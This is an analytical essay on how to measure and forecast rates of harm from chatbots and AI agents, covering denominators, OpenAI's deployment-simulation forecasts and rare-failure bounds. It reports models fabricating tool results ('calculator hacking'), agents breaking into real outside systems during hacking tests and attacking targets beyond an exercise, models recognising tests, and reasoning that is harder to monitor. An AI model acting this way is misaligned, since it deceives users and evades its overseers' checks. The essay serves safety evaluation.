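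Repeated events also make a rate less certain than it looks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, found that a small group of very heavy users accounted for most emotionally charged conversations. Total time spent on ChatGPT predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor the researchers measured. They warn that effects on such a small group may not show up in a platform-wide average or sample.

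The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that events are independent. Suppose a company finds 100 harmful conversations in one month and 130 in the next, with the same traffic. If each conversation involves a different person, the difference is just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But if each affected user has ten harmful conversations, the company has found 10 users and then 13, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error is then about three times (the square root of ten) as wide as the usual formula gives. The company can correct for this by calculating the interval with users as the unit instead of conversations, but an outsider who sees only the totals can't, because they don't show how many people were affected.

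### Agent tasks and hours

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or command line, often with little supervision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and changed the system so badly that the computer stopped working. A rate per message would be of little use here, since an agent may take hundreds of actions after a single instruction.

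The choice between actions and tasks makes a large difference. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing damage, and the chances are independent, a task of 10 actions goes wrong about once in 1,000 times. A task of 300 actions goes wrong about once in 34 times:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

A seller might prefer to quote the 1 in 10,000 figure, but customers buy finished tasks, so the rate per task is more relevant to them. That rate also changes over time, because customers give agents longer tasks as the models improve. Damage per task can then rise even if each action is as safe as before. The customer may still be better off, since one long task may replace twenty short ones.

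Harm per hour depends on how fast an agent works. An agent that works twice as fast does the same damage in half the time, so its hourly rate doubles. It is also unclear whether ten agents that share a job for an hour should count as one hour or ten. A steadier measure might be the hours a skilled person would have needed for the same work, though somebody has to estimate them.

Most of an agent's actions, such as reading a file, can do little damage, so for many purposes the best denominator is the number of tasks in which the agent had permission to do something hard to undo, such as deleting data or spending money. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Developers could use the same logs to count how many of these tasks ended without an incident.

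### Only the conversations where the harm could arise

For chatbots, the equivalent is to count only risky conversations, such as those in which a user talks about suicide, so that growth in other uses cannot dilute the rate. The result is one of two factors in the rate per user:

bad replies per user = risky conversations per user × bad replies per risky conversation

The number of risky conversations depends on how the company defines "risky". Suppose a model replies badly in 50 of 1,000 conversations with explicit talk of suicide, a rate of 5%. The company then widens the category to include another 4,000 conversations with vaguer remarks, and the model replies badly in 20 of them. The rate drops to 70 in 5,000, or 1.4%, even though the model hasn't changed. The wider definition may well be better, but the company can't compare the new rate with the old one.

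A more basic problem arises when the chatbot helps create the risky situation. People have suicidal crises for many reasons unrelated to AI, so it can be fair to measure only how the model responds to them. But when someone becomes emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, ChatGPT is always part of the cause. Suppose a company makes its chatbot warmer, and conversations with overattached users rise from 1 million to 2 million. It also trains the model to handle these conversations better, so the share with bad replies falls from 10% to 5%. The company could announce that it had halved the rate, although there would still be 100,000 conversations with bad replies and twice as many conversations with overattached users.

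OpenAI estimated that bad replies in the area of emotional reliance fell by about 80% in recent traffic. This doesn't show whether more or fewer people were becoming attached. To know that, we would need the share of users showing attachment at two different times, and OpenAI gave it, as 0.15%, for only one. The same applies to delusions, to the extent that chatbots encourage them.

### When the mix of users changes

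A rate can even fall while every group of users becomes worse off. In this invented example, harms are per 100,000 conversations.

| | Conversations, year one | Rate | Harms | Conversations, year two | Rate | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1 billion | 1 | 10,000 | 4 billion | 1.1 | 44,000 |
| Teenagers | 100 million | 5 | 5,000 | 100 million | 6 | 6,000 |
| Everyone | 1.1 billion | 1.36 | 15,000 | 4.1 billion | 1.22 | 50,000 |

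The rate of harm per conversation rose 10% for adults and 20% for teenagers, yet the overall rate fell by about a tenth because adults, who have the lower rate, went from 91% of conversations to 98%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If the age mix had stayed as it was in year one, there would have been 17,000 harms in 1.1 billion conversations at the new rates, and the overall rate would have risen to 1.55 per 100,000 conversations.

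The real shifts are probably smaller than in the example. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* found that over a year the share of messages from people over 35 grew by 5%, with increases in almost every country. OpenAI also reports that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. If the model handles a crisis less well in Burmese than in English, a growing share of Burmese conversations could raise the overall rate even while the model improves in both languages, and a single worldwide figure would not separate the change in users from the change in the model.

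In some comparisons, the numerator and the denominator come from largely different groups of users. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage and concludes that usage is rising substantially faster, a result that held under different assumptions. But the usage index consists mostly of consumer figures, while the proposal is mainly about businesses and agents, as it acknowledges. Suppose consumer use grows tenfold while agent use only doubles, and incidents with agents triple. Incidents would have risen much more slowly than overall usage, even though agents caused 50% more incidents per use. Varying the assumptions doesn't solve this problem, because the comparison lacks a count of what agents do. The conclusion may be true of chatbots, but insurers shouldn't use it to price policies for agents.

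### Harms that happen outside any conversation

Some harms occur when no user is present. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues quote, covers harm from both the development and use of AI systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models.

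A rate per conversation or per user leaves out these four break-ins. Including them wouldn't help, because four events divided by billions of conversations is practically zero, however dangerous the tests were. A developer could instead divide by the number of test runs in which a model had hacking tools and might have been able to reach the internet, since those runs were the opportunities for this harm. That number would probably be small enough to make the four break-ins look much more serious.

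Other harms begin with a user, but someone else suffers them. A fraudster can use one conversation to write a message and send it to 10,000 people. The company counts one conversation, and its logs do not include the people at risk. For fraud, the exposed group is everyone criminals target. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers do not disclose their activity and that nobody reports the failed attempts. They concluded that they could not classify the trend for deepfake scams or cyberattacks.

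For voice-cloning fraud, they did reach a classification, but only by using the general population at risk as the denominator instead of the people fraudsters had tried to deceive. They call the general population a weak denominator. A country's population hardly changes from year to year, so the rate rises and falls almost exactly as the raw count does.

Abraham and colleagues based their denominator for deepfakes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They added up the stars, which are roughly bookmarks, that users had given to eight popular deepfake projects, and halved each star's weight every two years. This gives a number that changes over time, but it doesn't measure how many deepfakes people make, because programmers can star a project without using it and people who use phone apps add no stars. If people switched from these projects to commercial apps, incidents per star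 would rise sharply even if the apps were no more harmful. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such stand-ins are imperfect. A survey that asked people whether anyone had made a deepfake of them would be more informative than any figure about the tools.

### Matching the denominator to the decision

The right denominator depends on what someone is about to decide.

| Decision | What to divide by |
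|---|---|
| Whether a new model should replace the old one | Risky conversations, with the same definition and mix for both models |
| Whether a teenager should use a chatbot | Teenage users, over a stated period such as a school year |
| Whether an agent may delete files or make payments | Tasks in which the agent has that permission |
| Whether testers may give a model hacking tools | Test runs with those tools |
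| Whether voice-cloning fraud needs a new law | People whom fraudsters target, or the whole population if nobody knows |
| How many crisis specialists a company should employ | Nothing, since the number of people in crisis each week matters more than any rate |

A regulator that oversees a whole service may need both a rate per conversation and a rate per user. If bad replies per suicidal conversation fall while bad replies per user rise, the model is handling each crisis better, but more users are in crisis or are talking to the chatbot about it more often. Finding out why they come might then do more good than training the model further. If both rates rise, the regulator has a reason to look at the model first.

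## Forecasting rates before release and bounding rare failures

A company about to release a new model has no real conversations with it to sample. It can run safety tests, but these mostly use deliberately difficult prompts, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Models can also often recognise a test, and may behave better during one. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of standard test, and about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations.

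OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to replay old conversations with the new model.

### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation has five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
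3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Have a grader count the replies that fall into each category. If it finds harassment in 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The replayed conversations contain real requests, so nobody has to guess what users will ask. The conversations also look real to the model, since GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic.

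However, the simulation replaces only one reply, and everything before it comes from a conversation with the old model. That could matter for harms that build up slowly. If a new model is a little more flattering in every reply, a user may hold much stronger false beliefs after 50 messages, but the simulation includes only conversations with the less flattering model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, in what they describe as preliminary experiments.

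### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven cover content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly cover dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before inspecting the outcomes. They then checked the GPT-5.4 forecasts against about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026.

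The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than this and some were much worse.

| | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
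| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast implied that the rate of this behavior would fall sharply, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate.

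OpenAI's usual tests rely on hard prompts, which are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The hard prompts and the simulation both cover nine of the categories. In these categories, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%), which is little better than chance. But three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed a single prompt, so the test could not detect a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 out of 10. Fixed prompts have a real weakness when every model passes them, but the simulation's advantage in the other categories amounts to two cases.

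A simpler method is to assume the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was not more accurate than this overall. For GPT-5.4 it did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for both methods. The simulation's forecasts correlate strongly with the observed rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but last year's rates would probably correlate strongly too, because fabricated facts are far more common than extremism under every model.

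Where GPT-5.4's rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of 11 categories. Where the rate had changed less, the simulation was more accurate in only 3 of 9. OpenAI emphasises the large changes because a company most needs to know about those. That's fair, but those categories can be identified only after release, and they are the ones where assuming no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

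Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set, but OpenAI could have used only the first to decide on the release. In the first set, the simulation's rate estimates were not significantly better than those from hard prompts (p = 0.13) or the previous rates (p = 0.64). In the second set, after the team corrected two errors in the inputs, the advantage over hard prompts was just significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

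### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model was the same, any difference from the observed rates beyond chance had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, did. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since addressed the problem.

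Changes in what users ask are harder to fix. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' hidden instructions during these periods, so not all of the variation comes from users. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used conversations from December and January, more than five weeks before the forecast period. Replaying only the most recent conversations would probably help. A single rate for a model also averages over weeks that may differ a lot, so a forecast should name the period it covers.

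Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Predictions from replaying 100,000 of its conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. People who know that strangers will read their chats may well avoid the most sensitive subjects, so I expect WildChat to be weakest on the harms that families and health officials worry about most. Still, an outside auditor could use it to compare models from different companies, which no company's private data allows.

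### Rates in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI now publishes simulated rates in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that graders would mark about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns, or about 1 in 1,800, as potential violations of the harassment policy. OpenAI expects the rate in actual use to be lower, because the estimate doesn't account for other safeguards that can act on a reply. It also warns that the method is experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

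Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. Nearly all of the apparent 85% fall from the earlier model's figure seems to come from changes to OpenAI's simulation. When OpenAI ran both models through the new version, harassment was not among the categories with a significant change.

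The comparison within the new version is more reliable because both models replied to the same conversations. Forbidden sexual content rose by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad replies on mental health fell by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI called a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories. With ten categories and no real changes, this threshold can produce about one "significant" result on average.

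Because the method changed, OpenAI also could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts after release, which is the fifth step of its own procedure. It says it will prioritise this check in future cards. In the meantime, it tested the new method by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content, and most of those errors were small enough to be due to chance. For dishonesty and similar behaviour, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance.

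### Comparing two small counts

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent's next step depends on files and online services that may have changed since the original task, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the company wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. This model has access to the record of the original task and can run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A third model then compares a real and a simulated version of the same task and tries to identify the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time.

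OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replayed 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff with both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A third model picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, so the imitation was good but detectable. A monitor for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system, flagged 73 tasks for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%).

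Astra's rate is 0.47 times Sol's, but both counts are small enough for chance to matter. When events are rare and independent, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root. That gives an approximate 95% interval of 23 to 45 for Astra's 34 flags and 56 to 90 for Sol's 73. For the ratio of two counts, the usual method works with logarithms, where the standard error is

√(1/34 + 1/73) ≈ 0.21

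Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting back, gives a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.70. The true reduction could be between about 30% and 69%, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. If the monitor had flagged only 3 tasks for the new model and 6 for the old one, the ratio would have been almost the same, at 0.5, but the interval would have run from 0.13 to 2.0. The new model's rate could then have been twice the old model's.

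The formula assumes that the two counts are independent, which is only approximately true here because both models attempted the same tasks. Some tasks probably lead both models to misbehave, and that overlap makes the comparison more precise. For example, if both models had been flagged on the same 20 tasks, the interval would narrow to 0.34–0.64. It would widen if most of the flags came from a few similar projects.

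Two problems besides sample size cast doubt on the halving. The monitor judges misbehaviour partly from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so Astra may get fewer flags for the same conduct. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

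Sol is also a weak baseline, because OpenAI had reported in July that it took serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, both in the simulation and in real use by OpenAI's staff. The published rates can't show whether Astra is better or worse than GPT-5.5. Astra's rate is 0.063% and the rate published for GPT-5.5 in April was 0.01%, but OpenAI has since changed the monitor's categories and the mix of tasks.

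*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card OpenAI published in November for the next models. These models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If models come to recognise simulations as readily as ordinary tests, deployment simulation will lose one of its main advantages.

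### What zero failures can show

Neither Sol nor Astra received a flag at the monitor's highest level, which is for misbehaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. A count of zero puts an upper limit on the true rate, which could still be above zero.

Suppose each task fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting through n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

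(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 54,218 coding tasks, the bound is about 1 in 18,000. A company whose agents carried out a million similar tasks a day could therefore have up to 55 such failures a day, even though none occurred in the simulation.

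| Conversations tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures this would allow in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

A test of a million conversations with no failures is still compatible with 3,000 failures in the next billion. That would be trivial if the failures were rude replies, but not if they were working instructions for a weapon.

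The rule applies only to failures that the grader would catch. If it catches half of them, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. A grader could realistically miss failures that nobody has foreseen. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested how its monitor would handle unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour by removing individual categories from its instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, though it still gave most of them a lower rating.

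Williams and colleagues used a more cautious bound for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. They assumed that an audit of 700,000 replies would find any new type that appeared at least ten times, though not necessarily one that appeared only once, and that there were at most ten new types to find. On those assumptions, the audit could rule out new types that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. A type at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such types, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

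The audit found no new types. The resulting bound is nearly seven times as high as the rule of three would give for the same sample, and it still depends on the audit being as good as assumed. The only evidence for that assumption is that an automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have discovered calculator hacking before that model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and the audit might have missed a rarer or subtler problem.

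Both bounds also depend on conversations being random draws from ordinary use, and attackers' conversations are not. Someone who discovers a prompt that makes the model misbehave can send it a thousand times and post it online, so a failure that once occurred in one in a billion conversations may become common within days.

### Failures too rare for a random sample

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI says the lowest rate its own experiments can practically measure is about 1 in 200,000 messages. Simulating more conversations lowers that limit, but a company would need 3 billion without a failure to show that failures happen no more than once per billion conversations on average.

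One way to do better is to oversample the conversations that look risky and then give each of them less weight, as Pinterest does with its images. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of deployment simulation. For an invented example, suppose a billion conversations contain 100 failures. A random sample of a million would most likely contain none. But if the 1% of conversations with the highest risk scores contain 80 of the failures, a random sample of a million from those 10 million should contain about 8. Each sampled conversation represents 10 in the group, so the estimate for the group is about 80 failures.

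The correction is simple arithmetic, and it is accurate on average as long as every conversation had some known chance of being sampled. But if the company also samples a million of the 990 million conversations that looked safe and finds no failures, there could still be up to 2,970 failures among them by the rule of three. The company has learned a lot about the failures its risk score can detect but very little about the rest. It could claim a low total only with good evidence that the score rarely misses a failure, which is hard to get for a kind of failure the company has hardly ever seen.

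Testers can also construct a risky situation and measure how often the model fails in it. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to the Astra system card, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Turning the first result into a rate requires knowing how often real tasks resemble this one. If 1 task in 100,000 did, a 12% failure rate would produce about 1.2 failures per million tasks, so a replay of 54,218 tasks would almost certainly contain none. The institute also noted that Astra often considered whether the exercise was simulated, so it could behave differently in a real situation.

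*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead uses near misses to predict failures that have not happened yet. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a given harmful reply. This probability is tiny for most prompts, but the highest probability among them rises as one tries more prompts, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way.

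In an invented example, the worst of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the harmful reply, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 100,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance and the worst of a million will have a 1 in 10 chance. A company that tried each of the first 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures, but it could use these probabilities to forecast failures among a million prompts.

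The method comes from extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. They take the prompts with the highest scores and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score. For many distributions these points lie close to a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

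The first difficulty is measuring probabilities as small as 1 in 100 million, which are too low to find by reading replies. A developer can instead calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful text, but this works less well for behaviour such as encouraging a delusion, which can take countless forms. For such behaviour, the developer has to generate many replies to each prompt and still cannot measure the smallest probabilities.

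The forecast also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range and that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts users will send. A different kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test, such as a new trick for getting round the model's rules, could be far more dangerous than the line predicts. The same problem affects every method that starts from old conversations. If a new model is the first that can manage someone's bank account, the old conversations will contain hardly any requests to do so, and replaying a billion of them would reveal little about how the model handles the money.

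## Telling a change in harm from a change in use or reporting

After a release, a company or regulator usually has figures for two periods and wants to know why they differ. Mengesha and colleagues propose a procedure for finding out using public data. The analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, then checks which grew faster.

The first step is to fill in a four-part template called a "monitoring question". For chatbots and self-harm, the subject at risk is conversations between Americans and chatbots. The opportunity for harm arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the AI encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The answer could be different if the question covered only teenagers.

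The analyst then estimates harm and exposure with the best evidence available, which falls into one of four tiers.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | Population figures and a survey of how many people scammers contact |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | An estimate from security specialists |
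| 4 | Abstain | No estimate |

Analysts abstain if the experts cannot agree or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. The final result is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two estimates.

The two trends together give one of four classes.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

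An escalating harm needs an urgent response. A concentrating harm affects fewer people but more severely, so they may need targeted protection. The classes describe direction, not size. A harm can hurt more people every year and still be classed as "mitigating" if use grows faster than the harm does.

The method works well for driverless cars. American companies reported 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The mileage for 2025 is the weak point, because they scaled it up from figures for Waymo, the largest operator. Waymo's share of the industry could be 49%, based on miles, or 68%, based on crash reports, and they used the average. The rate for 2025 would be about 7.5 with a 68% share and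 about 4.4 with a 49% share. Both are below 9.4, so the fall in the crash rate is much more certain than the exact rate for 2025.

They abstained for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, and nobody knows how many attacks failed.

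### The estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure by applying OpenAI's 0.15% to the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which they estimated had grown from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They estimated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of conversations with a bad reply. They inferred that share from OpenAI's test results, and put it at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

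With these inputs, the number of conversations seeking support rose from 4 million to 12 million a year, and the number with a bad reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure tripled, while the share with a bad reply fell from 60% to 33%, or 0.56 of its earlier level, so the class is "mitigating".

Applying the same inputs to single weeks shows a much bigger swing than the annual totals do. The July figure is approximate because it uses an interpolated number of users.

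| | Conversations seeking support, per week | Share with a bad reply | Conversations with a bad reply, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 | about 240,000 | 60% | about 145,000 |
| December 2025 | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

According to these figures, harm rose almost fivefold and then fell back to its starting level. A regulator who saw only the annual totals would think at the end of 2025 that total harm was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misreads a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change.

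To express their uncertainty, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, choosing both factors by judgement. They then drew random values within those margins many times and classified each draw. They reported that 58.6% of the draws were mitigating, 31.6% were unclassifiable and 9.8% were escalating.

These percentages are scores adjusted for disagreement among the draws, not plain probabilities. With the same inputs, about 82% of draws come out as mitigating, 14% as escalating and 4% as too close to call. The method then shifts weight to "unclassifiable" if the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. Here that leaves about 68% (82% minus 14%) for the named classes, split between mitigating and escalating in proportion to their draws. The 58.6% score for mitigating is therefore deliberately cautious, and the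 evidence for a fall is somewhat stronger than it suggests, if the assumed margins of error are right.

Those margins are flawed because the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, whereas Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. If they overestimated the number of users by half, harm and exposure would both be too high by half and the error would cancel in the ratio. The fall to 0.56 therefore depends almost entirely on the three shares of bad replies, 60%, 20% and 8%. The number of users matters only because it determines how much weight each month gets.

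### Testing the inputs

The 0.15% figure comes from October 2025, but the study applies it to every week of both years. Exposure therefore triples only because the number of users triples. If people also became more willing to confide in chatbots, exposure grew faster than that, and so did total harm.

The 2.4 million and 4 million are unreliable because the shares of bad replies come from test conversations that OpenAI made deliberately difficult. The ratio between the years could still be right if the test exaggerates every model's failures by the same factor, and there is some evidence that it does. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, failures on OpenAI's automated test fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%. OpenAI estimated that failures in real traffic fell by 65%.

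The study's shares imply that bad replies fell by 87% between GPT-4o, the older model, and the October version of GPT-5, but clinicians who compared the two models' answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found only 52% fewer bad ones. Applying the 52% reduction to GPT-4o's 60% share of bad replies gives about 29% for the last three months of 2025 instead of 8%. Harm per exposure for the year would then be roughly 0.7 to 0.8 of its 2024 level, depending on how the model performed in August and September. The class would still be "mitigating", but total harm would not have returned to its starting point. In December 2025, about 105,000 conversations per week would include a bad reply, more than three times as many as in January 2024.

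The study also applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. This matters more in the second year because ChatGPT's market share fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. If other chatbots handled a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 and still replied badly in 60% of them, the overall share of bad replies would be 42% instead of 33%, and the ratio would be 0.70. Using the clinicians' figure as well would bring the ratio to between 0.8 and 0.9.

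Some of these products may well be worse than ChatGPT. Character platforms, where users talk to invented personas designed to be agreeable, are popular with teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing these platforms separately. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations, although Gemini is the second-largest chatbot.

I think harm per conversation probably fell, since it decreases under each of these alternatives. But the fall could easily be 15% rather than 44%, and most of the evidence for it comes from one company's tests of its own models.

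### When a bias cancels and when it does not

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels because a stable bias cancels out. Suppose a company detects a fraction k of all harms. Then

measured change = (k₂ × harm in period two) ÷ (k₁ × harm in period one)

If k is the same in both periods, it cancels out, so a company that detects only a tenth of the harms in each period can still measure a doubling correctly. The formula also gives the change in k that would fully explain a result. For example, the measured fall to 0.56 would reflect no real change if the tests had exaggerated failures 1.8 times as much for 2024 as for 2025.

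Even a constant rate of false alarms distorts the measured relative change in harm, because false alarms add to the count instead of multiplying it. Say a classifier catches every real case but also wrongly flags 0.05% of conversations. If the true prevalence doubles from 0.05% to 0.10%, the flagged share rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, and the company would report a 50% increase. For rare harms, a stable classifier can therefore hide much of a real rise or fall.

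Often k changes even when harm does not. If a new classifier catches 90% of cases and the old one caught 70%, the count rises by 29% with the same amount of harm. The company can correct for this by running both classifiers on the same stored conversations. A policy change can have a similar effect, since a stricter definition of a bad reply counts more replies as bad. The company could then regrade a sample of old conversations under the new rules, if it has kept them.

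A new default model can also affect the measured failure rate, especially if testers chose the prompts because an older model had failed them. Suppose the old and new models each fail at random half the time on the same 100 prompts. Testers try each prompt once on the old model and keep the 50 or so that it fails. The old model's recorded failure rate on those prompts is 100%, while the new model will fail about half of them, so it will seem twice as safe even though the two are equally safe. Testers can avoid this by running the old model again on the prompts they kept.

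When OpenAI launched the October version of GPT-5, it had begun to redirect sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and it also expanded access to crisis hotlines. A fall in bad replies across ChatGPT might therefore come from the new model or from sending more people to it. The cause makes no difference to a user in distress, but it matters to anyone judging whether the model improved.

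Changes in the user population are harder to correct for. A classifier that works best in English will miss more cases as more users write in other languages, so k will fall even if the software doesn't change. The company would have to measure k separately for each large group of users. It should also compare several weeks on each side of a change, because misbehaviour rates can vary a lot from week to week even when the model stays the same.

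### Japan's breach reports

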